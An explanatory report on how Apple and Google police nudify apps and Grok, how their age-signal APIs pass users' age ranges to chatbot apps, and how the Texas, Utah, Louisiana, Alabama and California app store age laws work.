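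The investigations also led some developers to fix their apps, which a count of removals leaves out. Bizo Mobile, the Polish maker of a dress-up app, said its product "should not behave in this way" and updated the Android version the same day. When the testers tried DreamFace again in the spring, it would no longer show a woman naked, though it still put her in a bikini.

Outsiders prompted every removal in the table, which is less encouraging. Apple says it also rejects and removes many nudify apps on its own initiative, but it hasn't published a number. Its yearly totals for stopped apps and closed accounts don't count nudify apps separately. Google's spokesperson told the Tech Transparency Project that the company investigates when people report violations.

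### Pressure from officials and campaigners

On 1 April Senator Ossoff wrote to Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, asking for the missing figures by 1 May. He asked how many people Apple employs to identify nudify apps, how many user reports it had received in the past year, and how many such apps it had found and acted against on its own initiative. A regulator would probably want the same numbers, since they would show whether Apple finds nudify apps itself or waits for others to report them.

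On 19 May a coalition of 55 civil society groups, led by the women's rights group UltraViolet Action, asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google. EPIC, which joined the call, says the coalition accused the two stores of "driving and profiting from the deepfake abuse epidemic".

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, went further in July, sending both companies cease-and-desist letters to demand that Apple remove eight apps and Google five. Most were advertised as face-swapping tools. TechSpot reports that Chiu accused the companies of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal deepfake pornography, because they host the apps, process the payments and keep a share. The letters are only demands, so Chiu didn't have to prove his case. If a court accepted his argument, a store's commission would become evidence against the store.

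Apple responded the same day, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*. It had removed three of the eight apps and was closing their developers' accounts. It had told the developers of four others to fix violations or risk removal. It didn't say what would happen to the eighth.

On 18 November, the three senators who had written about Grok questioned tech companies again, this time about nudify apps in app stores and online advertising, as Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026) records. They warned of action in Congress if the companies didn't crack down, according to AppleInsider's *Senators turn up the pressure on Apple* (2026).

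### Apple's rules of October 2026

Apple had meanwhile tightened its guidelines on 16 October, extending its child exploitation ban (section 5) to alternative distribution. Guideline 1.2 now requires developers to prevent and remove intimate images made without consent, and those who fail to do so risk losing their app. Guideline 2.5.19 targets "bait-and-switch" apps, which hide a function during review and reveal it after approval. Rechsteiner (2026) explains in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* that the developers of these apps also risk expulsion from Apple's developer programme.

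Apple had already banned nearly all of this. In its announcement, the company said that it had "long" prohibited pornographic material, including nudify apps, and that it also prohibited hidden features. In *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, Tsai (2026), who develops Mac software, argues that review can't stop bait-and-switch apps and that Apple can only punish the deception afterwards, which stronger wording wouldn't change.

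He seems right about disguised apps like those in WIRED's network. The new rule at least states the penalty clearly, which may help Apple close an account without a long argument over whether the app complied on the day of review. The Tech Transparency Project found the other nudify apps by typing obvious words into the search box and trying the apps that came up. Apple could do the same every week from ordinary customer accounts. It could also follow the explicit advertisements that lead to its store pages, which might expose some of the disguised apps too.

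Harsher penalties could also hurt honest developers. Tsai quotes Phillip Shoemaker, a former head of Apple's App Review, who says he kept the guidelines deliberately vague so reviewers could judge new kinds of app. Shoemaker describes an AI photo developer whose account Apple closed for manipulative or misleading behaviour. The notice didn't specify an app, version, date or screenshot. He says a separate fraud team made such decisions in his time, but since mid-2026 App Review has closed accounts itself with no apparent oversight. Shoemaker is now an outsider and can't see Apple's internal checks. Still, a developer whose model occasionally produces a bad image would want to know which image led Apple to close the account.

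### Why a store might spare a large app

xAI got much better treatment than that developer. Apple told it what was wrong and let it try again at least twice, while the app stayed on sale. Part of the difference is reasonable, since Grok is a general assistant that people use for many things and an app built to undress people has nothing worth saving. Apple also gave warnings to four of the apps on San Francisco's list, so second chances aren't only for famous companies.

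Neither company has publicly explained why it kept Grok in its store, except that Apple told the senators the app had improved. Any other motive is inferred from the companies' interests, some of which are well documented.

Lax enforcement is often attributed to money. Apple and Google take up to 30 percent of in-app purchases and also sell advertisements to developers. The Tech Transparency Project infers that this revenue "may be why" the companies have been less than vigilant. According to the market research firm AppMagic, the apps in the January study had earned $117 million over their lifetimes, so the two stores' combined share was at most about $35 million, a tiny sum for either company.

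The October study gave a far larger figure for the apps' revenue, $3.9 billion. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, mistakenly treats this as the revenue of Apple and Google, whose share at 30 percent would be at most about $1.2 billion. Sherman is campaign director at UltraViolet, which has been pressing for action against both stores. The jump from millions to billions suggests that the October list includes some very popular general-purpose apps, whose customers mostly pay for other features. A store might hesitate to remove such an app because it would lose all its income from the app over one feature.

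xAI's fix was to limit Grok's image editing to subscribers, so the app stores stood to earn a commission from anyone who subscribed through the app to use the feature. There is no evidence that this influenced either store's operator.

Stores can earn money even from nudify tools they don't host. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that some nudify websites, and most nudify bots on the messaging service Telegram, accept payment in Telegram Stars, credits that users can buy through the App Store or Google Play. Apple and Google would have to confront Telegram, another very large app, to cut off that money.

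Apple and Google both compete with Grok, which should in theory encourage them to remove it but would also make a removal look self-serving. Fortune (2025) reports that Musk threatened legal action against Apple in August 2025 over its app rankings, when ChatGPT was the top free app in the US and Grok was sixth. Musk claimed that Apple was favouring OpenAI, whose chatbot it had built into its devices, and called this a clear antitrust violation. Five months later, Apple had to decide whether to remove Grok. Its lawyers would surely have remembered the threat, though Apple has never said that it affected the decision.

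Antitrust law also gives Apple a reason to enforce its rules. In court battles with Epic Games and other developers, Apple defended its commission partly by arguing that it pays for reviews that keep the store safe, as 9to5Mac notes. A judge might find that argument less persuasive if Apple had taken no action and left the world's best-known deepfake tool in the store. The senators made a similar point.

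Free speech is another possible reason for keeping X in the stores. Removing it would have made it harder for people to reach a network they use for news and political argument, and many would have called it censorship. Neither company is known to have given this reason. If the senators' account of the immigration apps is accurate, both companies removed lawful speech tools when the government pressed them, so a principled commitment to free expression can't be the whole explanation.

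### The case for private threats

Apple's handling of Grok is defensible. Within about a month, xAI had changed the product enough for Apple to approve it, and outside testers later found that the app refused to undress women. Removing Grok wouldn't have disabled existing copies or Grok's website, and it would have used up Apple's strongest threat. xAI had to take that threat seriously because iPhone users rely on the App Store. Musk may also have found a private warning easier to accept than a public ultimatum.

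However, both apps stayed available while the images spread. Apple alone decided what "substantially improved" meant and published no test that others could repeat. People whose photos had been altered had no way of knowing that Apple had found a violation. Other developers of image tools learned nothing from the case until April, though they might have checked their own filters in January if they had known about the violation.

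Apple could have told the public that it had found violations and set a deadline, and still kept most of its leverage. Secrecy also makes it impossible to compare the two stores. Google may have pressed xAI just as hard or done nothing, and it has received neither credit nor blame.

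## How an age signal travels from the store to the chatbot

Chatbot providers that treat teenagers and adults differently can ask Apple or Google for a user's age range, known as an age signal. Apple's system is called Declared Age Range, and Google's is Play Age Signals. Both are APIs (application programming interfaces), sets of commands that let an app request something from other software.

### How an account gets its age

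The age comes from the user's account with Apple or Google. Adults type in a birth date when they open an account, and in most places nobody checks it. Where the law requires more, Apple asks people to confirm that they are adults. Apple's *If you're asked to confirm that you’re an adult* lists three ways to do so: Apple can look at the account's history, or the user can add a credit card (not a debit card) or scan a government ID. People who choose not to confirm can keep using the phone, but they can't download apps rated 18+ or turn off certain safety settings.

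A parent normally provides a child's age when setting up the child's account. On Apple devices, that account belongs to a Family Sharing group, which links a family's accounts. Since iOS 26, Apple has let parents correct a wrongly entered age. On Google, the parent manages a supervised account through Family Link. In American states that make stores check ages, Google requires new users to verify their age or accept supervision.

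The link between the accounts also lets the parent control the signal. In most regions, parents using Apple's system can choose to always share the child's age range, have the phone ask each time, or never share it. When Apple announced the system in *Helping Protect Kids Online* (2025), it said developers would receive the range "if and only if parents decide". However, because of a Texas law, Apple always shares the range for accounts created in Texas on or after 4 June 2026, and parents can't turn this off.

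### How the app asks and what comes back

On an iPhone the exchange has four steps:

1. The app checks which legal requirements apply to this user. Apple works this out from the user's region and account settings.
2. The app requests an age range, naming up to three ages that matter to it. A chatbot that names 13, 16 and 18 sorts its users into four groups.
3. The phone asks the user for permission to share the range, unless a parent's setting or local law has already settled the matter.
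4. The app receives either a refusal or a range, with a label for how somebody set the age.

According to Apple's *AgeRangeService*, the system may replace the app's chosen ages with ones that fit local regulations. In *The Consent Lifecycle*, the software engineer Crosley lists the Texas age groups as under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. A provider with a minimum age of 14 therefore can't tell from the signal whether a Texan in the 13-to-15 group is old enough.

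Google's *Request age signals* sets out a similar procedure. The app asks for access and gets one of three answers: shared, not shared, or verification required. The last applies where the law demands verification and the user hasn't completed it, in which case the app should send the user to the Play Store. If the answer is "shared", the app can request the signal itself. Google's *Understand age signals responses* lists what it contains:

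- the lowest and highest age in the user's range, by default 0–12, 13–15, 16–17 or 18+
- the source of the age, in four tiers from A to D
- whether a parent has approved the app's significant changes, and the date of the latest approval
- an ID for a supervised child's copy of the app, which Google uses to report that a parent has withdrawn approval

Developers can replace the default ranges by entering up to three minimum ages, at least two years apart. They can change these only once a year.

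Google started returning age signals in Brazil on 17 March 2026. Google's *Use Play Age Signals API (beta)* says the Texas signals cover accounts created after 28 May, a slightly earlier cut-off than Apple's. TechRepublic's *Google Plans Global Rollout of Privacy-Focused Age Signals API* (2026) reports that in July the company planned to offer the system worldwide later in the year. Apple's API needs iOS 26 or later.

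Google also requires developers to use age signals only to provide age-appropriate content and experiences in compliance with the law, according to its *Play Age Signals overview*. They may not use the signals for advertising, marketing, profiling or analytics, so a chatbot company can't use them to count its teenage users for a sales presentation. Only the app that requested a signal may use it. If a developer breaks these terms, Google can cut off its access and remove its apps.

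### What each signal proves

| Apple's label | Google's tier | Where the age came from | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared | A | The account holder (Google may or may not have confirmed it) | Only that somebody gave this age |
| Guardian-declared | B | A parent or guardian | That the adult who manages the account vouches for the age |
| Confirmed | C | A credit card or government ID; for Google also an email address, selfie or tax ID | That the account holder is probably in the range |
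| Confirmed | D | For Google, a government ID with a selfie, or a digital ID | That a document supports the age |

The app receives the label but not always information about how the user's age was checked. k-ID's *Apple iOS "confirmed" age signals are now accepted*, a notice from a company that provides age checks, explains that Apple has returned only these three labels since iOS 26.5. Earlier versions had separate labels for payment cards and government IDs. Google's Tier C label covers both users whose age Google assessed from an email address and users who showed a passport.

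Google returns tiers C and D only in regions where verification is mandatory. Elsewhere, an adult who has verified with a digital ID and agrees to share the result appears as Tier A, the same as someone who made up a birth date. Providers there can't reward users for proving their age to Google because they can't tell which users have done so.

How strong a signal needs to be depends on what the provider does with it. Few adults pretend to be 14, so a self-declared age of 14 is enough reason to switch on the teenage version. But a 14-year-old has an obvious motive to claim to be 18, so a provider should want a confirmed signal before it unlocks adult features. k-ID likewise doesn't let self-declared or guardian-declared ages bypass its own verification.

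A parent's statement of a child's age is usually more reliable than the child's own, though some parents enter a higher age so that the child can use a particular app. Apple confirms that the parent is an adult but doesn't verify the child's birth date. Even a document check verifies only the account holder's age, and someone else may be using the phone.

### When the app changes

In some places a parent's approval of an app doesn't cover later "significant changes" to it, so the parent has to approve them separately. Apple handles requests for this approval through its PermissionKit software. The sample app in Apple's *Implementing age assurance and permissions* checks whether the law requires consent and requests the user's age range. If the user is a minor, it sends a description of the change to the parent's device. If the parent refuses, the app stops the minor from using it. Adults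 with confirmed accounts only have to acknowledge the change, but the sample app blocks adults who haven't confirmed their age until they do.

Apple leaves developers to work out which changes are significant under the law. Its only concrete example, which Crosley traces to the Texas statute, is a change in the app's age rating. Rating changes could soon affect many chatbots. Some will move up to 18+ when their developers answer Apple's new question about romantic companions. Those developers would then have to ask parents in Texas to let their children keep using the app.

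It's less clear whether a new model counts as a significant change. It probably does if it starts remembering users or talking aloud, but probably not if it is only slightly better at algebra. The parent sees only the developer's description of the change, and Apple gives "We've made improvements to the app" as an example of what not to write. A chatbot provider could instead write that the assistant now remembers past conversations and uses them in its replies.

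Some parents will take hours to answer or never answer at all. In the meantime, the provider has to keep the child out of the changed features, and possibly out of the whole app. Crosley also found an apparent flaw in Apple's sample code, which stops listening for answers after the first refusal. If a parent refused and then approved a minute later, the app would miss the approval, at least until someone restarted it. Google instead includes the current status (approved, pending or declined) in its age signal.

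### When a parent withdraws consent

Parents can also withdraw consent for the whole app. Apple then stops it from launching on the child's device and sends a RESCIND_CONSENT notice to the provider's server, if the provider has set one up to receive it.

A chatbot provider needs that notice more than the maker of an offline game does. The child's account, conversations and subscription are on the provider's servers, and blocking the app doesn't block the website. Unless the provider also locks the account, a teenager whose parent has just withdrawn consent can open a browser and continue the same conversation.

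The notice includes an identifier that Apple creates for each Apple account that downloads the app, but not the child's name or chatbot username. To find the right chatbot account, the provider must have stored that identifier with it beforehand. Crosley warns that a company that didn't will receive notices it can't match to anyone.

Restoring access is harder still. In Apple Developer Forums' *Declared Age Range*, a developer asked how a server can learn that a parent has approved the app again after withdrawing consent. The developer had found no such signal in Apple's documentation, and the post had no replies. The app could therefore open again while the account stays locked. The provider will probably need a support process for unlocking the account, including a way to check that the request comes from the parent.

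### One Texan teenager, three different signals

Suppose Elena, a 15-year-old in Texas, wants to use the general assistant from the earlier examples, which Apple rates 16+. Suppose also that its provider accepts users aged 13 and over and has a restricted version for minors.

| | New Apple account | Account made before 4 June 2026 | Parent's shared tablet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the app receives | 13–15, guardian-declared | Her real range, a false adult age, or nothing | 18+, perhaps confirmed |
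| Parent's role | Must approve the download | Approves it only if the family uses Ask to Buy | Is the account holder |
| What to switch off | Everything unsuitable for a 13-year-old | The same, unless the app receives a confirmed adult signal | Nothing, on the signal alone |

If Elena's account is new, she must belong to a Family Sharing group. Ask to Buy is permanently on, so her parent must approve the assistant whatever its rating. The app then receives her age range, 13 to 15, and an indication that a parent supplied her age. If she had claimed to be an adult, Apple would have asked her to prove it before she could use certain services.

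Apple and Google leave it to the provider to decide what a user in the 13-to-15 range should get. The age-rating questionnaire is a reasonable place to start. The provider could switch off whatever would push the app's rating above 13+, such as the open web browser, romantic role-play and frequent sexual content. Medical answers need more care, because a 15-year-old may have good reason to ask about contraception or a rash, and a cautious answer is probably better than none. The provider should also disable some features the questionnaire leaves out, including editing photos of real people and sending users pleas to come back. Since the app can't tell a 13-year-old from a 15-year-old, the provider has to plan for the younger child.

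The age signal from Elena's older account is harder to predict. In *Declared Age Range*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, Pinkney, posting as an Apple engineer, wrote that existing accounts would not be affected. The phone would presumably treat her as it would a teenager in a state without such a law. If her parent set up the account and allows sharing, the app receives the right age range. If she opened it herself with a false birth date, the app may receive a self-declared 18+. If she or her parent declines to share, the app receives no age.

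Several developers have asked Apple how older Texan accounts behave, apparently without an answer. In *Age assurance in Texas*, another forum thread, a developer reports that some Texan users could decline to share their age range even though the phone had indicated to the app that sharing was mandatory. A provider shouldn't assume it will receive an age signal for every Texan user.

The tablet produces the strongest signal but the worst result, because Apple reports the age range of whoever is signed in, and that is Elena's mother. Her mother may have confirmed her age with a credit card, so the app would accept the signal and give Elena the adult version. To prevent this, the provider could require a fresh check before it opens sexual or romantic features, such as the owner's fingerprint or a PIN, though a PIN won't help if Elena knows it.

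Signing out doesn't always solve the problem. One developer on the forum reports switching a device from a parent's Apple account to a child's while keeping the data on it. The phone returned an error instead of asking for the child's age range, and the app let the child in. If an app can detect that the account on the device has changed, it should discard the old age.

### When no signal comes back

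A missing signal can mean that the user refused, that a parent has turned off sharing, that the phone is too old or that the request failed. The missing signal alone does not show that the user is a child, since many adults would rather not share their age. The provider can give these users the adult version, give them the restricted version until they prove their age, or turn them away.

The right choice depends on the app. The homework helper can work as usual because every user gets the same mild product. The general assistant should probably start in its restricted version and offer users another way to prove they are adults. The romantic companion has no suitable version for minors, so it should stay closed until the user passes an age check.

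The app should also treat a technical error differently from a refusal. It can retry after an error, but asking again after the user has refused achieves little. *Privacy And security Questions*, another thread on Apple's forum, says that the phone automatically declines later requests for the same ages until the user changes a setting. Google shows its prompt a few more times and then stops showing it.

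### When the signal contradicts other evidence

Some providers estimate users' ages themselves. Suppose Elena declared herself an adult on an older account, but she asks the assistant for help with ninth-grade biology and mentions her braces. Her self-declared age is weaker evidence than those details, so the provider should switch her to the restricted version and let her appeal.

If the adult signal is confirmed, the most likely explanations are a shared device or a mistaken age estimate. A parent may also be asking about a child's homework. One mention of ninth grade isn't enough reason to lock out somebody who has shown Apple a driving licence, so the provider could restrict only the current conversation, or ask for a new selfie, before it changes the whole account.

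The signal can also be lower than the estimate, such as a signal of 13–15 for a user estimated to be 25. The provider should then keep the restrictions. If the age on the account is wrong, the parent can correct it. An adult who waits a few days for full access suffers much less harm than a child who gets sexual role-play by mistake.

### When the same user logs in on the web

A website doesn't receive the app's signal. If Elena signs in on her laptop, the provider can carry over the restrictions from her phone, run a separate age check, or treat her as a new user. The last option makes the restrictions very easy to avoid.

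Google's terms let only the requesting app use the age signal. Read literally, they stop a provider from saving "under 16" to Elena's account and applying it on the website. A cautious provider could give every web user the restricted version until they pass the provider's own age check. That would protect Elena without using Google's data, but it would annoy many adults.

### What the provider now knows in law

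Apple's *Declared Age Range* tells developers that they are "solely responsible" for complying with the law. The age signal can increase that responsibility, because some laws apply only if a company actually knows that a user is a child.

The American children's privacy act works this way for services with a general audience. A provider that has never asked users' ages may be able to say it didn't know that one of them was 11, but it would find that very hard to argue after receiving a signal of 0–12. A parent's approval of the download wouldn't by itself count as the consent the act requires, since the provider must also tell the parent what it collects. Elena's signal of 13–15 doesn't trigger that act, but it can trigger duties under newer chatbot laws that protect users the provider knows are minors.

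California's Digital Age Assurance Act, as passed in 2025, goes further by treating a developer that receives a signal as knowing the user's age range, even if the developer ignores the signal. The rule starts on 1 January 2027 and covers every platform on which the developer offers the application. This coverage is in tension with Google's one-app limit, although Google permits uses that comply with the law. If a developer's own information is clear and convincing evidence of a different age, the developer must rely on that information instead of the signal.

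Providers can't safely avoid learning users' ages by not asking. The Texas law is in force after the Supreme Court declined to block it in July (ABC News, *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law*, 2026), and Apple says developers must check users' ages wherever the law requires it. A chatbot company also has evidence that most app makers don't. If Elena has told the assistant that she is 15, the company's logs may show it, and a court could ask why the company relied on her mother's credit card instead.

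## US laws that make app stores check age

The rules for Elena's new account come from the *App Store Accountability Act*, which the Texas Legislature passed in spring 2025 by large majorities in both chambers. Utah had passed the first such act that March, and Louisiana and Alabama have also passed one. All four acts make app stores check users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app, but only the Texas duties apply so far. Utah's act mirrors a federal bill from Senator Mike Lee, according to KSL's *How will big tech comply with Utah's first-in-the-nation child protection laws?*

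The Texas, Utah and Louisiana statutes don't mention AI. They cover chatbots because chatbots are apps, so the parental consent requirement is the same for a romantic companion app as for a calculator app.

### How an accountability act works

In Texas the process has five steps:

1. Someone in the state opens an account with an app store. The store verifies which of four age categories the person belongs to: child (under 13), younger teenager (13 to 15), older teenager (16 or 17) or adult.
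2. If the person is a minor, the store links the account to a parent's. It must verify that the parent is an adult and has legal authority to make decisions for the child.
3. The store asks the parent to approve each download and each purchase, including purchases inside an app. It shows the parent the age rating, the content that led to it, what personal data the app collects and how the developer protects that data.
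4. The store tells the developer the user's age category and whether the parent has consented.
5. The developer checks both for every user.

The store must get separate approval for each download or purchase. A 15-year-old who buys a pack of extra messages from a companion chatbot every week needs a parent's approval every week.

Texas requires only a "commercially reasonable" method of verifying age, so a store doesn't have to see everyone's ID. Checking that an adult has authority over a particular child is harder, because a child's adult brother would also pass an age check. The act protects stores that apply "widely adopted industry standards" consistently and in good faith, so they probably don't have to ask for a birth certificate.

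Parents don't have to approve apps for college entrance tests or certain emergency services. A crisis hotline's app qualifies if it collects only the data it needs, works without an account, and is run by or in partnership with a public body, a nonprofit or an authorised emergency service. A commercial chatbot for mental health support would normally not meet at least one of these conditions.

The act doesn't bar minors from any app. A Texas parent can approve an 18+ romantic companion app for a 13-year-old unless the store's rules or the developer's terms forbid it.

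### What the developer must do

Texas requires developers to rate each app and in-app purchase using the state's four age categories, and to give the store the reasons for each rating. Apple's 13+, 16+ and 18+ ratings match the Texas categories, and its 4+ and 9+ ratings both fall under "child". Google Play's American ratings fit less well because Mature 17+ starts midway through the older-teenager category.

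The developer may use the age category only to enforce age limits, comply with the law and set safety features. It must delete the personal data it got from the store once it has verified the user. A chatbot provider will still need to know that Elena is a minor after that, so it will presumably keep her account set to the restricted version and delete the age category. The act doesn't address whether that setting also counts as data to delete.

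Developers also can't enforce their terms of service against a minor who agreed to them without a parent's consent. The developer of a subscription chatbot might therefore be unable to enforce the fee or any promise not to sue.

A developer breaks the law by "knowingly" misrepresenting an age rating or the reason for it. The act excuses developers who apply widely adopted industry standards consistently and in good faith, so an honest but questionable answer to one of Apple's vaguer questions probably isn't a violation.

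The act sets no fine, but any violation counts as a deceptive trade practice under an existing Texas law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Apple and Google, is suing to overturn the act. CCIA's *Litigation to Protect Free Speech and Interstate Commerce* puts the penalty at $50,000 per violation, plus payments to consumers.

### How the four states differ

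| State | When the duties apply | Who enforces them | Can families sue? | Court status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | From 6 May 2027 | Families only | Yes, over certain violations | CCIA withdrew its suit in April 2026 |
| Texas | Now, after an injunction that ended in practice on 28 May 2026 | Attorney general | Depends on the deceptive-trade law | In force during an appeal |
| Louisiana | From 1 July 2027 | Attorney general | The act creates no such right | No known challenge |
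| Alabama | From 1 January 2027 | Attorney general | Yes | CCIA sued in October 2026 |

Older guides give earlier dates for Utah and Louisiana because both states rewrote their laws in 2026. Alston & Bird's *Louisiana delays app store accountability effective date to July 2027* gives Utah's new date as 7 May, but the Utah Legislature's *Utah App Store Accountability Act Amendments* (2026) set it at 6 May. The Louisiana Legislature repealed the state's 2025 act before it took effect and replaced it with *House Bill No. 977* (2026).

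Utah's App Store Accountability Act doesn't let parents sue an app store for failing to verify ages or ask for parental consent. The law firm Wiley, in *Utah Amends App Store Accountability Act (ASAA)*, explains that the state attorney general can no longer enforce the act and that parents of a harmed child can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The statute allows these suits only over its list of prohibitions. A store may not enforce a contract against a minor without parental consent, knowingly misrepresent information to the parent, or share age data improperly, and developers face similar bans. The duties to verify ages and ask for consent are in a different subsection, and a store that ignored them would mainly risk being unable to hold minors to its terms. Families might still have a remedy under another law.

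Louisiana's attorney general can fine a company up to $10,000 for each violation, but must first give it 45 days to fix the problem. A store that shows a good-faith effort to comply isn't liable.

State laws also differ on existing accounts. Texas and Louisiana require a check when someone creates an account, so a teenager who already has one may not be checked. Utah gives stores 12 months from May 2027 to check existing accounts too. Alabama's law covers every account holder in the state, according to *Apple and Google's trade group sued Marshall over Meta-backed app store law* (Everett, 2026).

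Louisiana's act covers more devices than the Texas or Utah laws, including computers, game consoles and virtual reality headsets as well as phones and tablets. It also requires a parent's consent before a minor opens an app that came with a phone. Utah has a related rule that requires the developer of a preinstalled app to ask the store for an age category and consent at first launch. This might cover a preinstalled Gemini app. Whether Siri AI is covered is less clear, because both states exempt "core operating system functions" and neither explains whether these include a built-in assistant.

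From May 2027, app stores in Utah must block minors' accounts from downloading an app if its developer asks them to. This option would suit adults-only chatbots. Anthropic could use it to stop teenagers in Utah from downloading Claude on Android phones, even though Google Play rates the app Teen.

Providers will also need different rules for conflicting evidence. Suppose the store reports that a user is an adult, but the provider's own records suggest that the user is 15:

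- Texas protects a provider that relied on the store's information in good faith. Records pointing the other way would make good faith harder to show.
- Utah makes the provider use the lower age when it first sets up safety features or defaults.
- Louisiana lets the provider rely on the store unless it actually knows that its own information is more accurate, for instance because the user showed it proof of age. It must then use its own information or the lower of the two ages.

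A provider that always used the lower age would have the least trouble in these states, though some adults would get the restricted version by mistake.

### California's law relies on a stated age

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, also known as AB 1043, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mondaq's *Utah first state to amend its App Store Accountability Act* lists it among the accountability acts "in modified form", though it differs greatly from the others. As passed in 2025, the act requires the operating system to request, during setup, the age or birth date of the person who will use the device. The system then gives apps an age range on request. The act does not require anyone to verify the answer or a parent to approve downloads.

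The age range that apps receive depends on who sets up the phone. A parent who sets one up for a 14-year-old will usually enter the right age, and every app that requests the range will receive 13 to 15. If the 14-year-old sets it up alone, apps may receive a false adult range. The state attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

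California's approach collects less information than the Texas one and should be easier to defend in court, since adults don't have to prove their age. But it gives parents no say over particular chatbots. If Elena moved to California, she could download the romantic companion without anyone asking her mother, and the companion's provider would have to act on her age range.

### When a chatbot adds a voice companion

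Suppose the provider of the general assistant adds a voice companion, a named character that remembers past conversations and costs $10 a month. The app already sells a subscription to a faster model. In Texas, developers must notify the app stores before making a "significant change", which is one that meets any of four grounds listed in the act. Utah's amended act lists fewer grounds.

| Ground | Texas | Utah, from May 2027 |
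|---|---|---|
| New types of personal data | Yes, if the provider collects voice recordings | Yes, on the same condition |
| A different age rating or content description | Yes, if the character is romantic | Yes, on the same condition |
| New purchases or advertisements | Yes, because of the new subscription | No, because the app already sold one |
| A material change in what the app does or how it feels to use | Almost certainly | No longer a ground |

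Louisiana's list is close to the Texas one. In Texas, the new subscription alone makes the change clearly significant. The last ground probably applies too. In *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, read a "material" change as one that could influence whether a parent lets a child keep using the app. A parent who approved a tool for homework questions might well object if it became an AI companion.

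Developers must give notice only of significant changes to the app's "terms of service or privacy policy", although the last ground concerns how the app works. The voice companion would almost certainly require new terms to cover the recordings and the fee. But a provider could switch to a model that flirts more readily without changing either document. It could then argue that it didn't have to notify anyone, even though many parents would want to know.

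Once the provider notifies the stores, each store must contact everyone who consented to a minor's use of the earlier version and ask for consent again. Adult users don't need to consent under the act. If Elena opened her account after the law applied, her mother gets the request. If the account is older, her mother may never have consented under the act, in which case the store has nobody to ask and Elena could start talking to the companion that evening.

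If her mother refuses, Elena could lose the whole assistant. The store must obtain consent for her "continued use" of the app, and the act has no option to refuse the new feature but keep the old ones. It also contains no deadline for the parent's answer and no mention of refunds. The provider could switch off the companion for Elena and argue that the app hasn't changed for her. That seems fair, but a court might not accept it.

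Publishing the voice companion as a separate app would be simpler. Elena's mother would then have to make a decision only if Elena tried to download it, and Elena would still have help with biology if her mother said no.

In Utah, the provider could add the companion to the assistant without asking parents. The addition wouldn't count as a significant change if the companion were friendly rather than romantic, had no advertisements and collected no new types of data, no matter how strongly children became attached to it.

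### The Texas case so far

CCIA sued Texas attorney general Ken Paxton on 16 October 2025. A student group, Students Engaged in Advancing Texas, and two minors brought a parallel case. Robert Pitman, a federal judge in Austin, heard both cases on 16 December, according to The National Law Review. A week later he blocked the state from enforcing the act, which was due to take effect on 1 January. Texas appealed the same day.

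Many companies then put aside their preparations, according to Morrison Foerster's *Texas App Store Law Takes Effect After Fifth Circuit Stays Preliminary Injunction* (2026). On 6 May 2026, Pitman refused to suspend his injunction. CCIA welcomed the decision in *Judge Denies Texas’ Request to Enforce Its App Store Law* (2026).

On 28 May the Fifth Circuit suspended the block on Texas's age requirements for apps. Its two-paragraph order gave no reasons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Lifts Block on Texas Age Requirements for Apps* (2026). In *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things*, the law professor Eric Goldman, who opposes all laws requiring online age checks, objects that an unexplained order changes people's legal position while making an appeal nearly impossible. The panel replaced that order on 4 June with one that gave reasons.

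These two dates probably explain why Google's cut-off for new Texas accounts falls a week before Apple's.

On 6 July, the Supreme Court refused CCIA's request to restore the injunction, ABC News reports. The refusal leaves the act in force during the appeal but doesn't settle whether the act is constitutional. Texas filed its last written argument that month, and the Fifth Circuit scheduled a hearing for August. No decision seems to have followed, since CCIA's description of the case on 28 October mentions the suspended injunction but no later ruling.

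Texas has a separate law, easily confused with the app store act, that requires companies to filter content for underage users. Law360's *5th Circ. Will Review Texas Content-Filtering Law Ruling* reports that the Fifth Circuit will rehear a July decision on the filtering law. That decision didn't block or uphold the app store act.

### A bookshop or a contract with a child

The First Amendment dispute depends largely on how strictly judges should examine the act. They normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The state must then show a compelling reason for the law and use the least restrictive means available, and most laws fail this test. Intermediate scrutiny, which applies to advertising and other commercial speech, requires only a reasonable fit between the restriction and an important aim.

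Pitman applied strict scrutiny and treated the act as a content-based restriction, as JURIST's *US federal court blocks Texas app store age verification law* (2025) explains. *Judge blocks Texas app store age verification law* reports that he compared it to requiring bookshops to check every customer's age at the door. Children would need a parent's consent to enter and again to buy a book.

The Texas act covers more than chatbots. A teenager needs permission to download a newspaper, prayer or language-course app as well as a companion chatbot, and adults opening new accounts have to establish their age before downloading any of these. CCIA also objects that requiring developers to rate their own apps forces them to speak. In its Supreme Court filing, it called the act a "full-scale, first-of-its-kind assault on the First Amendment", as MediaPost's *Tech Group* (2026) reports.

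Texas describes an app download as a business deal. Attorney General Ken Paxton argued that parents should be able to "review the commercial transactions that app stores and developers are proposing" to their children, according to MediaPost's *Texas Urges Court To Uphold Law Restricting App Downloads* (2026).

The Fifth Circuit largely agreed. It reasoned that a store listing proposes a transaction even when the app is free, because users give their data in exchange. A minor who downloads an app must accept its terms, which may let the company track the child's location or take away the right to sue in court. The court therefore viewed the act as a regulation of commerce that needs to pass intermediate scrutiny at most. The judges thought it probably would, since age checks, consent and ratings help parents supervise what their children download and buy.

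The contract argument fits a companion chatbot well, because the user opens an account, accepts long terms, often pays every month and types in things that many people wouldn't tell a friend. The argument fits a free offline dictionary much less well, yet the act treats both alike.

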